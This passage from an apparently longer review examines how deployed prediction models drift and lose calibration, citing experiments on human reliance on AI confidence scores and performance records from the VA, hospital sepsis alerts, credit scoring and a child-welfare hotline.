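In the release task, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seem to recognise that the model is more likely to be wrong about unfamiliar defendants. But agreement also fell among participants who never saw the model's predictions while deciding. These participants can't have been reacting to its advice, so their own judgments must have differed from the model's more often on young defendants than on older ones.

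The reoffending task gives even less evidence that people noticed the model's poor fit. Agreement with the model's predictions fell significantly in all three groups that decided without seeing them, but in only one of the three groups that saw them. If people had been discounting the model's advice on young defendants, agreement should have fallen most clearly in the groups that saw the advice.

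Participants also had little to alert them that a case was outside the model's training data. A 22-year-old defendant looks ordinary to a person, even if the training data included no one that age. One version of the software let participants change details such as a defendant's age and see how the prediction changed. In the two crime tasks, people who used this version were more likely to call the AI's help useful, but they agreed with wrong predictions as often as those who saw a fixed explanation.

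In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short biographies left people unsure, so they relied on the model. This was reasonable because the model was still about eight points more accurate than they were. In the release task, people and the model were about equally accurate on young defendants, so even a participant who recognised every unfamiliar case would have gained little by using her own judgement instead.

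### Why confidence scores can mislead after a shift

Many models display a confidence score with each answer. The score can warn users of likely errors, but not of those caused by concept shift, because it depends only on the inputs. After the ward's concept shift, the screen still shows a 90% risk for patients who trigger an alarm, though only 40% of them now deteriorate. Users who learned from experience to trust the score have good reason to believe this outdated estimate.

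A covariate shift can also make the scores inaccurate if the model gives the same score to patients whose risks differ. Suppose it gives every mixed patient a 40% risk, when the real risk is 20% for the young and 60% for the old. With equal numbers of each, 40% is correct on average. If the old grow to three-quarters of mixed patients, half of the group deteriorates and the score is ten percentage points too low, even though no individual's risk has changed.

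In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured how much an AI's stated confidence influences people. They gave 184 participants 20 five-option logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw a scripted AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI answered ten puzzles correctly. Its label was appropriate in eight puzzles, with high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and misleading in seven.

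The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label matched whether the advice was correct, and by 2 points when it didn't. This compares two extremes, since even a well-calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the seven with misleading labels may have been harder. Participants hardly seemed to notice whether the label fitted. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the advice's usefulness at 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't. Their ratings varied more with the label's claimed confidence, averaging 2.48 when it was high and 1.87 when it was low.

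Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether an AI's confidence scores were accurate. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After judging ten photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

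Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one correctly identified the miscalibration. Guessing among the three options would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people chose "well calibrated", so they seem to have accepted the confidence scores as accurate. They had seen only ten cases, which is far too few to reveal a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy, even to someone who knows every answer.

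The scores nevertheless affected people's decisions on the next 30 photographs. With well-calibrated scores, the advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. With overconfident scores, people accepted more wrong advice and the gain was 7.2 points. With underconfident scores, they rejected more correct advice and gained 6.5 points. People alone were right about 65% of the time, so following every recommendation would have gained them about five points. Most of the further gain from choosing when to follow the AI therefore depended on well-calibrated scores.

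None of these participants saw the scores go wrong partway through. Dhuliawala and colleagues ran a betting game in which the model's confidence suddenly stopped matching its accuracy. Players then bet less, but they found out the right answer every time.

### Learning what a distorted score means

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score when they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) ran 50 trials with each of 200 people. Each trial showed an animation of coloured dots, an AI's claim about which colour was more numerous, and the AI's confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally numerous, so only the confidence score was useful. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the groups differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy.

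| What the scores were like | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant a correct answer | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation for how people translate a displayed confidence c into a believed chance v that the AI is right:

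ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its score. If b = 0 and w = 1, the user takes the score at face value. A negative w means she reads high confidence as a bad sign. After each answer, a rule much like the delta rule for reliability adjusts both b and w in proportion to how wrong her belief was.

In the group whose scores were too high, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while average w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. A person with the starting values would take a displayed 60% to mean a chance of about 70%, and a displayed 80% to mean about 80%. With the final values, she would take them to mean roughly 32% and 88%. The true figures were about 1% and 95%, so people learned the direction of the correction and much of its size.

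Participants found reversed scores much harder to learn. In the reversed-score group, 44% were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. According to the fitted model, these people ended with w close to zero, meaning they had learned to ignore the score but not to read it backwards. Like the successful learners, they had started by assuming that higher confidence means a better answer.

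These results are encouraging evidence that people can adjust, but the task was unusually easy to learn from. An ideal observer could use the scores to judge correctly whether an answer was right or wrong 97% of the time. The distortion was also present from the first trial, so nobody had to unlearn trust in a score that had been reliable for years.

A shift can also damage only some of the scores. After the ward's concept shift, a display of confidence would still show 90% for calm and alarming patients alike, although this is now true only of the calm ones. A nurse who learned a single new meaning for "90% confident" would arrive at the average over both groups:

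(70 × 90% + 20 × 40%) / 90 ≈ 79%

She would then trust the flags far too much and the reassuring scores slightly too little. To correct this, she would have to track the model's performance separately for flagged and unflagged patients.

### Telling users that the scores are wrong

The operator could tell users about a problem they can't discover themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with another 126 people. Before the first ten photographs, a message stated whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident and explained the term. Participants also learned whether their answer to each of these photographs was correct, and after the tenth they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. The next 30 photographs again came without feedback.

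Recognition improved greatly, with 32 of 42 people now identifying the underconfident AI and 31 of 42 the overconfident one, but their decisions did not improve. With the overconfident AI, the study's measure of accepting wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%, while its measure of rejecting correct advice rose from 73% to 80%. These changes roughly cancelled out, and using the AI raised accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment. With the underconfident AI, the gain was 7.0 points, compared with 6.5. Neither change in the gain was statistically significant.

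Participants who knew that the confidence scores were inaccurate also lost trust in the AI's answers, although these were as accurate as in the other groups. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. The message about the overconfident AI may also have contributed, because its example was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was ten. Someone who took 20 points off the average score of 80% would conclude that the AI was right 60% of the time, less often than people working alone, whereas taking off ten would have left it slightly ahead of them. But the example can't explain why people also rejected correct advice from the underconfident AI, since the message about that AI gave them a reason to trust it more.

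The experiment can't isolate the effect of the warning, because the people who received it also received feedback and accuracy totals. Comparisons with the first experiment are also limited, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. The experiment does show that people can correctly recognise a problem without making better decisions. To benefit from the warning, they also had to work out how far to discount each score.

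Vaguer messages seem to change behaviour less, for better or worse. Peters and Scharlau's general advice to be cautious barely changed how often people followed wrong recommendations. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the package that included a specific message changed behaviour considerably, but not selectively enough to help.

### Announcing a repair

Users may still distrust a model after an operator has fixed it and its accuracy has recovered. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves tested four messages for this situation: an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better and a notice that the developers had updated the underlying model. Participants read one of these messages or none after ten items on which the AI was mostly wrong. The AI then returned to 80% accuracy for everyone.

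Without a message, trust recovered only partly. Trust was highest after the update notice, about 0.7 points higher on the seven-point scale than with no message, and above its average before the failure. The apology ranked second, and the denial ranked last, with trust slightly lower than with no message.

After the notice, the AI was no more accurate than it had been at the start, and it had failed badly in between. Its record therefore gave participants no reason to end up trusting it more than they had at first. Perhaps they expected an update to bring improvements beyond a return to normal. Only 30 people per task saw each message, but the messages ranked in a similar order for shapes and animals.

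Pareek and colleagues did not include a group whose AI stayed bad after the notice, so their results can't show how quickly people would realize that a repair had failed. Operators may not realize it either. A data team may retrain the ward model on misleading outcomes and announce an update in good faith. If users have no feedback and few cases they can check, the notice might restore their trust in a model that is no better than before.

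### When a warning costs more than it saves

Suppose the data team suspects that the ward model has declined but isn't sure, and that a warning would make the nurse stop using it. Let m be the model's accuracy if nothing has changed, d its accuracy if the decline is real, and h the nurse's accuracy alone. If the decline is real, the warning gains her h − d. If it isn't, the warning costs her m − h. On average she gains from it only if

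chance that the decline is real > (m − h) / (m − d)

If a model is right 87% of the time at launch and a nurse working alone would be right 80% of the time, a suspected fall to 77% justifies a warning that makes her stop using the model only if the team is more than 70% sure of the fall. For a suspected fall to 50%, being about 19% sure is enough. If the model would still be more accurate than the nurse after the decline, such a warning isn't justified however sure the team is.

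Real users rarely abandon a model, and many gain more from it than the formula assumes because they can choose when to follow it. In Li and colleagues' study, even the overconfident AI raised people's accuracy by seven or eight points, a gain they would have lost by ignoring it. On this evidence, frequent warnings about small or doubtful declines would probably make decisions worse overall. The warnings might still be worthwhile if they prompted users to report errors. The banner on the surgical risk calculator, for example, asks for users' concerns.

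The case for a warning is stronger if it specifies which patients it applies to. On the ward, the team might tell the nurse that flags based on fever and fast breathing have become less reliable, and the nurse could still rely on the model for everyone else. To give this warning, the team would need outcomes that show where the new errors are. Neither Li and colleagues nor Pareek and colleagues tested a warning of this kind.

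It would also have to tell the nurse what to do with the flags. After the concept shift, the model flags 20 of every 100 patients, and 12 of those flags are wrong. Ignoring all 20 would therefore raise the number of correct calls from 77 to 81. But the other eight flagged patients deteriorate, and the nurse would miss them unless she examined them herself.

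## Performance records of deployed models

Long performance records show that some deployed models declined for years, while others stayed level and then dropped. The second pattern resembles that of the advisers in most laboratory experiments, although the deployed models' drops were much smaller.

### A national risk score before and during the pandemic

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses its Care Assessment Needs score to estimate the chance that a patient will die or be hospitalized within 90 days. It calculates the score every week for more than five million primary care patients and ranks them from 0 to 99. Several VA offices classify patients ranked 90 or above as high-risk.

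In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the algorithm that the VA built on 2016 data and introduced in January 2019. They compared one score per patient each December from 2016 to 2020 with outcomes measured the following March, for a total of 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They recalculated every score with the original formula, so the record includes years before the model's launch.

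The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how the model performed when it flagged everyone at 90 or above. "Bad outcome" means death or a hospital stay.

| December scores | Patients with a bad outcome | Flags that were right | Bad outcomes flagged | All calls that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.2% | 48.4% | 89.9% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48.2% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47.4% | 89.8% |
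| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50.2% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.2% | 48.0% | 89.9% |

None of the measures changed significantly from 2016 to 2018. After that, the share of flags that were correct fell by 2.7 percentage points in one year and 1.5 in the next. Overall accuracy stayed the same because the model raised more needless flags but missed fewer bad outcomes.

The share of flags that were correct fell almost entirely because bad outcomes became rarer. The model always flags a tenth of patients, so fewer flags can be correct when fewer patients have bad outcomes. If the model had kept flagging 48.4% of bad outcomes, their lower frequency alone would have cut the share of correct flags to 14.4%.

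The model's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, which was about right in 2016 but about a quarter too high in 2020. Anyone who monitored only this average would have seen no change.

Kolla and colleagues attribute the sudden drop mainly to the pandemic, but something else probably changed too. The larger decrease was between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and the 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to affect American hospitals. Bad outcomes in those 90 days were about 20% less common than a year earlier. Even if they had halved in the last two of the 13 weeks, the total would have fallen by only about 8%.

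To look for causes, Kolla and colleagues compared the model's inputs over time. Nineteen inputs, including telehealth use, clinic visits, hospital stays, blood tests and vital signs, had shifted markedly, mostly between 2019 and 2020. Diagnoses and prescriptions changed little. However, when they refitted the model without the inputs they suspected, its performance drifted just as much, which weakens their conclusion that those inputs contributed to the drift. They did not measure concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

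The drift also affected a VA quality measure, the share of high-risk patients who receive a palliative-care visit. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but among the high-risk patients who had a visit, the proportion without a bad outcome within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. A manager who saw only the share receiving visits would not have known that it now described a different group of patients.

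The main article breaks down the veterans by sex, race and place of residence, but gives no separate performance figures for those groups.

### What one nurse would see

Needless flags rose by an estimated 18,288 across the country between the 2016 and 2020 scores. Suppose one nurse is responsible for 1,200 of these patients. The model would flag 120 of them. About 98 of those flags would be needless over the next 90 days with the 2018 scores and about 103 with the 2020 scores, an increase of fewer than two a month.

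Over the same 90 days, the model would miss about six fewer bad outcomes, so her total error count would fall from 122 to 121. The number of correct flags also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about four, so she would have little reason to think the model had changed.

An ideal observer would do better, but would still need about 220 flagged patients to detect this fall, according to the CUSUM formulas with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 flagged patients. The nurse would need nearly six months to see that many, plus the 90-day wait for outcomes. Even this estimate assumes that each quarter's flags are independent, when many of the same patients would be flagged again. The VA's data team has over half a million flagged patients in each yearly set of scores, so it could confirm the same fall as soon as one set of outcomes came in.

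### Four hospital systems that declined over months

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the systems' formulas or thresholds during that time. System A, which predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, closely resembles the example ward model.

The study separates a model's calibration from its ranking, or discrimination, which is how well the scores put patients in order of risk. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To measure calibration, analysts fit a line:

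ln(observed odds) = intercept + slope × ln(predicted odds)

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUC before launch | First 6 months | Later | Slope before launch | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
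| C, outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the later period, system A's intercept was −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted the intercept and slope together, which is unclear from the article, a predicted risk of 90% corresponded to an actual risk of about 77%, 50% to 41%, and 5% to 8%. Staff who acted at a fixed threshold of predicted risk would have treated some patients needlessly and been falsely reassured about others.

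Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before ranking. The evidence is good for systems A and B, whose calibration slopes fell clearly in the first six months while their AUCs barely changed. It is weaker for system D, whose AUC fell by 0.03 over the same period while the uncertainty range for its slope still included 1.

The monthly charts show a gradual decline, but part of it appears to have been immediate. Across the four systems, the slope was 0.08 below its pre-launch value on average over the first three months, 0.11 over the first six and 0.14 over the first nine. If the slope had started at its pre-launch value and fallen steadily, the nine-month shortfall would have been three times the three-month one. The averages fit an immediate loss of about 0.05 followed by a further 0.02 each month. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the three-month figure runs from 0.05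 to 0.11. But Davis, Walsh and Matheny give a reason to expect an immediate loss. When a model moves from stored records to live use, data can arrive at different times or in a different form.

Missing data is a plausible cause of the later decline. In systems A and B, recent vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes were missing more and more often when the model ran, and calibration was worse in periods with more missing inputs. Changes in patient demographics had little association with calibration. These are correlations, and a change in how the wards worked could have affected both the data and the outcomes.

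The staff's response may also have contributed. Systems A and B, which lost the most calibration, used an escalation list and an alert to prompt staff to act. Successful treatment would make a sound model's high scores look too high, as on the example ward. But the outcome rate for system A stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so any such effect was probably small.

### When the order is right but the risks are wrong

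AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so it stays the same if every predicted risk doubles. A team that tracks only AUC can therefore miss a serious loss of calibration. Kolla and colleagues found that the AUC of the VA's score stayed stable while its predictions for the highest-risk patients no longer matched their outcomes.

Outside medicine, credit scores came to understate borrowers' risk. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) studied American borrowers before and after the pandemic. Between late 2019 and late 2023, the share of car-loan debt with overdue payments rose from 12% to 15% among subprime borrowers, defined here as those with scores below 620.

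Much of the rise came from changes in which people were in each score band. During the pandemic, government support and payment relief raised many scores, and the share of people with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18%. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) cites a New York Fed report that one mechanism was credit records treating homeowners who had paused their mortgage payments as if they were still paying. These homeowners' scores rose by an average of 14 points, twice the rise among other borrowers.

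When Driscoll and colleagues kept everyone at their 2019 score, the subprime overdue rate for late 2023 was 10.4% instead of 15.2%. The scores still sorted borrowers well. The overdue rate was 2.6% in the middle band and 0.3% in the top, and the smaller subprime group still held nearly three-quarters of all overdue car-loan debt. A lender who used the score to choose between applicants would have lost little, but one who assumed a given score still meant the same risk would have charged too little interest. FICO, which sells credit scores, reports a similar pattern for its own product, though it has an interest in showing that the ranking held.

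In this case the shock was abrupt, but its effects on borrowers took years to appear. Overdue rates fell to near-record lows while the support lasted, then began to rise in the second half of 2021. Anyone who judged the scores by overdue payments in 2020 would have thought that borrowers at every score had become safer.

### A decline in one group of patients

Overall accuracy is an average weighted by the size of each group, so a large fall in a small group hardly changes it. Women account for about 9% of the 1.7 million VA hospital operations studied in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). If a model's accuracy fell by ten points for women and stayed the same for men, overall accuracy would fall by 0.9 points. A one-point gain for men would be enough to offset that fall.

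Davis, Dorn and colleagues built three models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked their performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models follow the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator, but no hospital used these versions. Accuracy and calibration declined over the decade in all three, most in the readmission model. The pneumonia model's accuracy also rose and fell with the seasons, even though the month of surgery was one of its inputs. A team that compared one summer with the following winter could have mistaken this swing for a lasting decline.

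The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but more for Black patients. When the researchers updated the model to correct its calibration for patients as a whole, accuracy improved for both groups but the gap between them remained.

How the gaps between men and women changed depended on the measure. In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap widened over time, while the calibration gap narrowed only because calibration got worse for men. Anyone tracking only the calibration gap would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer when it was getting worse.

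A gap between groups does not always mean that a model has drifted. The US federal prison service uses a tool called PATTERN to predict whether a person will be arrested again or return to custody after release, and the law requires a review every year. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 and reports AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776. The Justice Department's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports 0.75 to 0.79 for earlier groups, so the tool's ability to rank people by risk had changed little.

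However, PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The tool's first versions had the same problem, so a check for change over time could miss it. The review also needed three years of follow-up for each person and appeared almost five years after the last of them left prison, so a review like this would be slow to reveal a decline that began today.

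### How widely models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (*Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, 2022) investigated how common model ageing is. They trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each combination of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 launches on random dates, each time training the model on one year of data and testing it after a random delay. They found some degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

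The 91% figure is not a failure rate for deployed models. Fifteen of the 32 datasets cover airports and 11 cover company shares, so many of the combinations resemble each other. The researchers also chose data without abrupt changes, so the study can't show how often outside shocks damage a model.

Even with such steady data, some models barely changed, some declined gradually, and others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after about a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors grew, so a user would have seen more very good and very bad predictions.

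Later work confirms that how fast a model's performance declines depends on how developers build it, but the model that declines most slowly is not necessarily the best one to use. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares several ways of training clinical models on one health system's records and tests the models at another. After two years, the performance loss ranged from 2.6% to 11.5%, depending on the method. One method lost only 1.8% after eight years, but it had the poorest worst-case ranking to begin with. *Drift Happens* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for image classifiers tested on dated yearbook photographs. The network that declined least averaged 62% accuracy on later pictures, while another that declined somewhat faster averaged 71%.

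A model's inputs also affect how well its performance holds up over time. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) tested credit models on loans made after the training period. Models that used conventional credit records stayed fairly stable, while the AUC of one that used phone data fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The paper tested only one later period, so this result is a rough guide. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) found somewhat lower AUCs on later borrowers for all three of its default models, but their ranking stayed the same.

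A model's measured performance can also fall because the cases have become harder. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 score of a fraud detector that nobody retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that are right. The steepest fall came as fraud became rarer. A model trained on the third period had a similar proportional fall, from 0.30 on the first period to 0.22 on the last. Ageing can't explain its better score on the first period, because that data was older than the model. The later frauds were probably harder for any model of this kind to find.

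### Is real drift gradual?

The clearest sudden change in these records occurred because a hospital began applying its model to a much broader group of patients. Davis, Walsh and Matheny tracked a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021, after the expansion, the figure jumped to 136, though it was still 22 among the original patients. Users in the newly added clinics would have seen poor performance from the first day, with no better period to compare it with.

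A readmission model at the same hospital showed no trend for two and a half years. In the last year of the record, observed readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predictions. This could mean that the model was losing calibration or that the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions.

| Record | How often researchers checked | Time course |
|---|---|---|
| Kolla and colleagues, veterans' risk score | Yearly | Level, then drops in two successive years |
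| Kopanitsa, four hospital systems | Monthly | Probably a small drop at launch, then a slide |
| Davis, Dorn and colleagues, surgical risks | Quarterly | Slide over ten years, with seasonal swings for pneumonia |
| Davis, Walsh and Matheny, suicide risk | Monthly | Level, then a jump after wider use |
| Davis, Walsh and Matheny, readmission | Monthly | Level, with a possible slide at the end |
| Driscoll and colleagues, credit scores | Quarterly | Sudden shock with effects over several years |
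| National Institute of Justice, reoffending | Yearly | Little change in ranking |

Real drift can therefore be gradual, sudden or both. There are too few records here to tell which is most common, and the apparent shape of drift depends partly on how researchers measure it. Kolla and colleagues had one score per patient each December, so they could not distinguish a drop in a single week from a decline over the whole year, or detect seasonal swings.

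Averaging can also make sudden drops look gradual. Vela and colleagues plot error against a model's age, pooling launches from many dates, and *Drift Happens* averages accuracy in a similar way. Suppose a hospital launches models at an even rate over two years, and then a new coding system lowers the accuracy of every model by ten points overnight. At the age of six months, a quarter of the models have been through the change, so the average loss is 2.5 points. At 12 months, half have, so the average loss is five points. Average accuracy falls steadily with age, although no single model declined gradually.

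Whether users notice a decline may depend more on its size than its speed. The reliability of the VA's flags fell by about four percentage points over two years, compared with 40 or more points in several of the laboratory experiments. If volunteers notice a laboratory drop within ten cases, that is little evidence that a nurse would notice a four-point drop, even if it happened overnight.

### What a performance record leaves out

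Most of these records are reconstructions. Kolla and colleagues recalculated scores for years before the VA launched the model, and the prison review did the same for people released before the current version of PATTERN existed. A reconstruction can miss faults that occur only in live use, such as a laboratory result arriving after the model has run. Davis, Walsh and Matheny avoided this problem by using predictions the hospital had stored during live use.

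The published systems are also a selected group. Kopanitsa excluded systems that the organisation retrained or whose thresholds it changed during the study. This makes the remaining declines easier to interpret, but it removes cases where staff noticed a problem and fixed it. Hospitals that keep no predictions, or never match them to outcomes, can't produce a performance record, and their models may decline more than those in the published studies.

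A performance curve also gives little evidence of whether anyone noticed a decline. The VA's data team could have seen the first drop in spring 2020, when the outcomes for the December scores came in, but the study does not report whether the team did. Kopanitsa did not measure trust or reliance, but systems A and B recorded how often staff acknowledged or overrode an alert. Those responses were barely associated with the decline in calibration. Staff may have missed the decline, or noticed it and kept clicking through the alerts as before.

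## Reports of who noticed and how

Unlike performance records, accounts of individual incidents sometimes include who noticed a problem and how. In the three cases below, nurses complained about one problem, researchers found another by checking old scores, and nobody has said publicly who found the third.

### A surge that nurses could feel

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported in spring 2020 that the hospital's sepsis alert was going off too often. The hospital paused the alert three to four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* later compared such reports with daily alert counts from four health systems, including Michigan's. The counts include at most one alert per patient per day.

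| Time from first covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

At these rates, a nurse with five patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to one every day. An operator who charted only the total number of alerts would have seen a smaller change. One week after the first case, the total was slightly lower than before because the hospitals were emptying. By the third week it had risen by 43%, while the share of patients with an alert had more than doubled.

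Some of this rise would have happened even if the model had no fault. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have had alerts, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to only 14% of the smaller number of patients. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from additional alerts.

The study did not measure accuracy, so the nurses' reports are evidence only of a heavier burden. Pausing the alert could have been sensible even if the model was still accurate, because many hospitals' procedures for responding to a sepsis alert assume a bacterial infection. A correct alert might therefore have prompted the wrong response to a covid-19 patient.

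Staff can complain about excess alerts, but when the model misses a case, there is no alert for them to notice. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* audited version 1 of the model at two county emergency departments in 2023. Of 5,433 visits with sepsis, 3,180 had no alert at all. The alerts that did appear could also seem more accurate than they were, because about 31% of visits with an alert involved sepsis at some point, but only 7.6% did within the audit's six-hour window. The audit had no earlier baseline, so it shows that the model fitted these departments badly but can't show whether its performance had declined.

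### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Workers on a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault in which some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model calculated some scores from false information about a family's history.

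The families had not changed, and the share of calls that workers sent for investigation stayed at about 45% after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. De-Arteaga and colleagues write only that the fault was discovered "some time after" the launch. They do not say who found it or how. The county has since fixed the queries.

The workers had not followed the wrong scores blindly. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Calls with the highest displayed scores had to be investigated unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers sent 66% of these calls for investigation, but only 57% of those whose correct score was too low to make it mandatory.

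This is good evidence that experienced users can limit the damage from a faulty model, but much weaker evidence that they noticed the fault. The workers could hear the call and open the original records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. Someone who judged each call on its own facts would disagree with the score most often when it was wrong, even if she never suspected a fault in the software.

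Corrections like these can hide a fault from the operator. After the launch, the share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, so the model may have helped overall, but a manager who looked only at this result would have had no reason to check the queries. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the model's inputs on screen might have helped workers spot the zeros, but might instead have led them to trust the display and stop opening the original records.

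### A decline that researchers went looking for

Users of the Veterans Health Administration's risk score also saw no surge in flagged patients, because the score ranks patients by risk and always flags the top tenth. If Michigan's alert had worked the same way, its nurses would have had no extra alerts to report.

Kolla and colleagues found the decline by comparing scores with outcomes. They began their analysis in January 2023, almost three years after the first outcomes that showed a drop, and published it in August 2025. They say they chose this score because it is widely used among a diverse population and has long records, and they do not list complaints as a reason. Someone at the agency may have noticed the decline before these researchers did, without publishing it.

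### Drivers who saw the outcome every day

Gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliveries for apps such as Uber and DoorDash, know what they earned each day, whereas nurses and hotline workers may never learn how a case ended. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers in four American cities a tool that estimated earnings for each hour of the week and recommended when to work. The estimates were averages of what drivers had earned in August 2023, just before the trial.

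Thirty-three drivers completed the trial, which covered seven days of use. After each day, drivers compared their earnings with the tool's estimate, rated their trust and said whether they would rely on the tool more or less the next day. They judged their earnings roughly equal to the estimate on 49% of days, higher on 23% and lower on 28%.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the fitted trust score was 3.70 when drivers thought they had earned at least as much as the estimate and 3.16 when they thought they had earned less. These figures compare days with the same actual dollar difference between earnings and estimate, so the driver's perception mattered in itself. But they are starting values, and in the model the gap shrinks by 0.12 points a day and disappears before the fifth day. Drivers who lost trust may also have left the trial, which would make later trust look higher.

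Perceived accuracy also affected reliance. Drivers were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep up their use of the tool after a day that met or beat the estimate than after a day that fell short (fitted probabilities of 0.625 and 0.411). This held for drivers with the same level of trust, and trust had no clear effect. But Chen and colleagues counted anyone who skipped the next day's survey as relying less, so part of the difference may reflect boredom with the study.

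A driver who earned at least as much as the tool estimated would count as satisfied even if the estimate was badly wrong, such as $100 for a driver who earned $200. If demand rose and the tool's estimates became too low, most drivers might have little reason to complain. One driver, however, ignored the tool's advice for hours when he thought it was underestimating his earnings.

Even with daily outcomes to go on, a single driver had a poor basis for judging the tool. Three of the seven drivers the researchers interviewed said their first day or two affected how willing they were to follow it for the rest of the trial. If 28% of days fall short by chance, about 8% of drivers (four of the 51) would start with two disappointing days in a row. Two of the seven wrongly thought the estimates left out tips and bonuses. A driver who compared the estimates with base pay alone would have found them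 too high.

The researchers could pool everyone's answers and see that high and low estimates roughly balanced. The tool used the same method and data throughout, so the trial can't show how quickly drivers would notice a decline.

### What users and operators each miss

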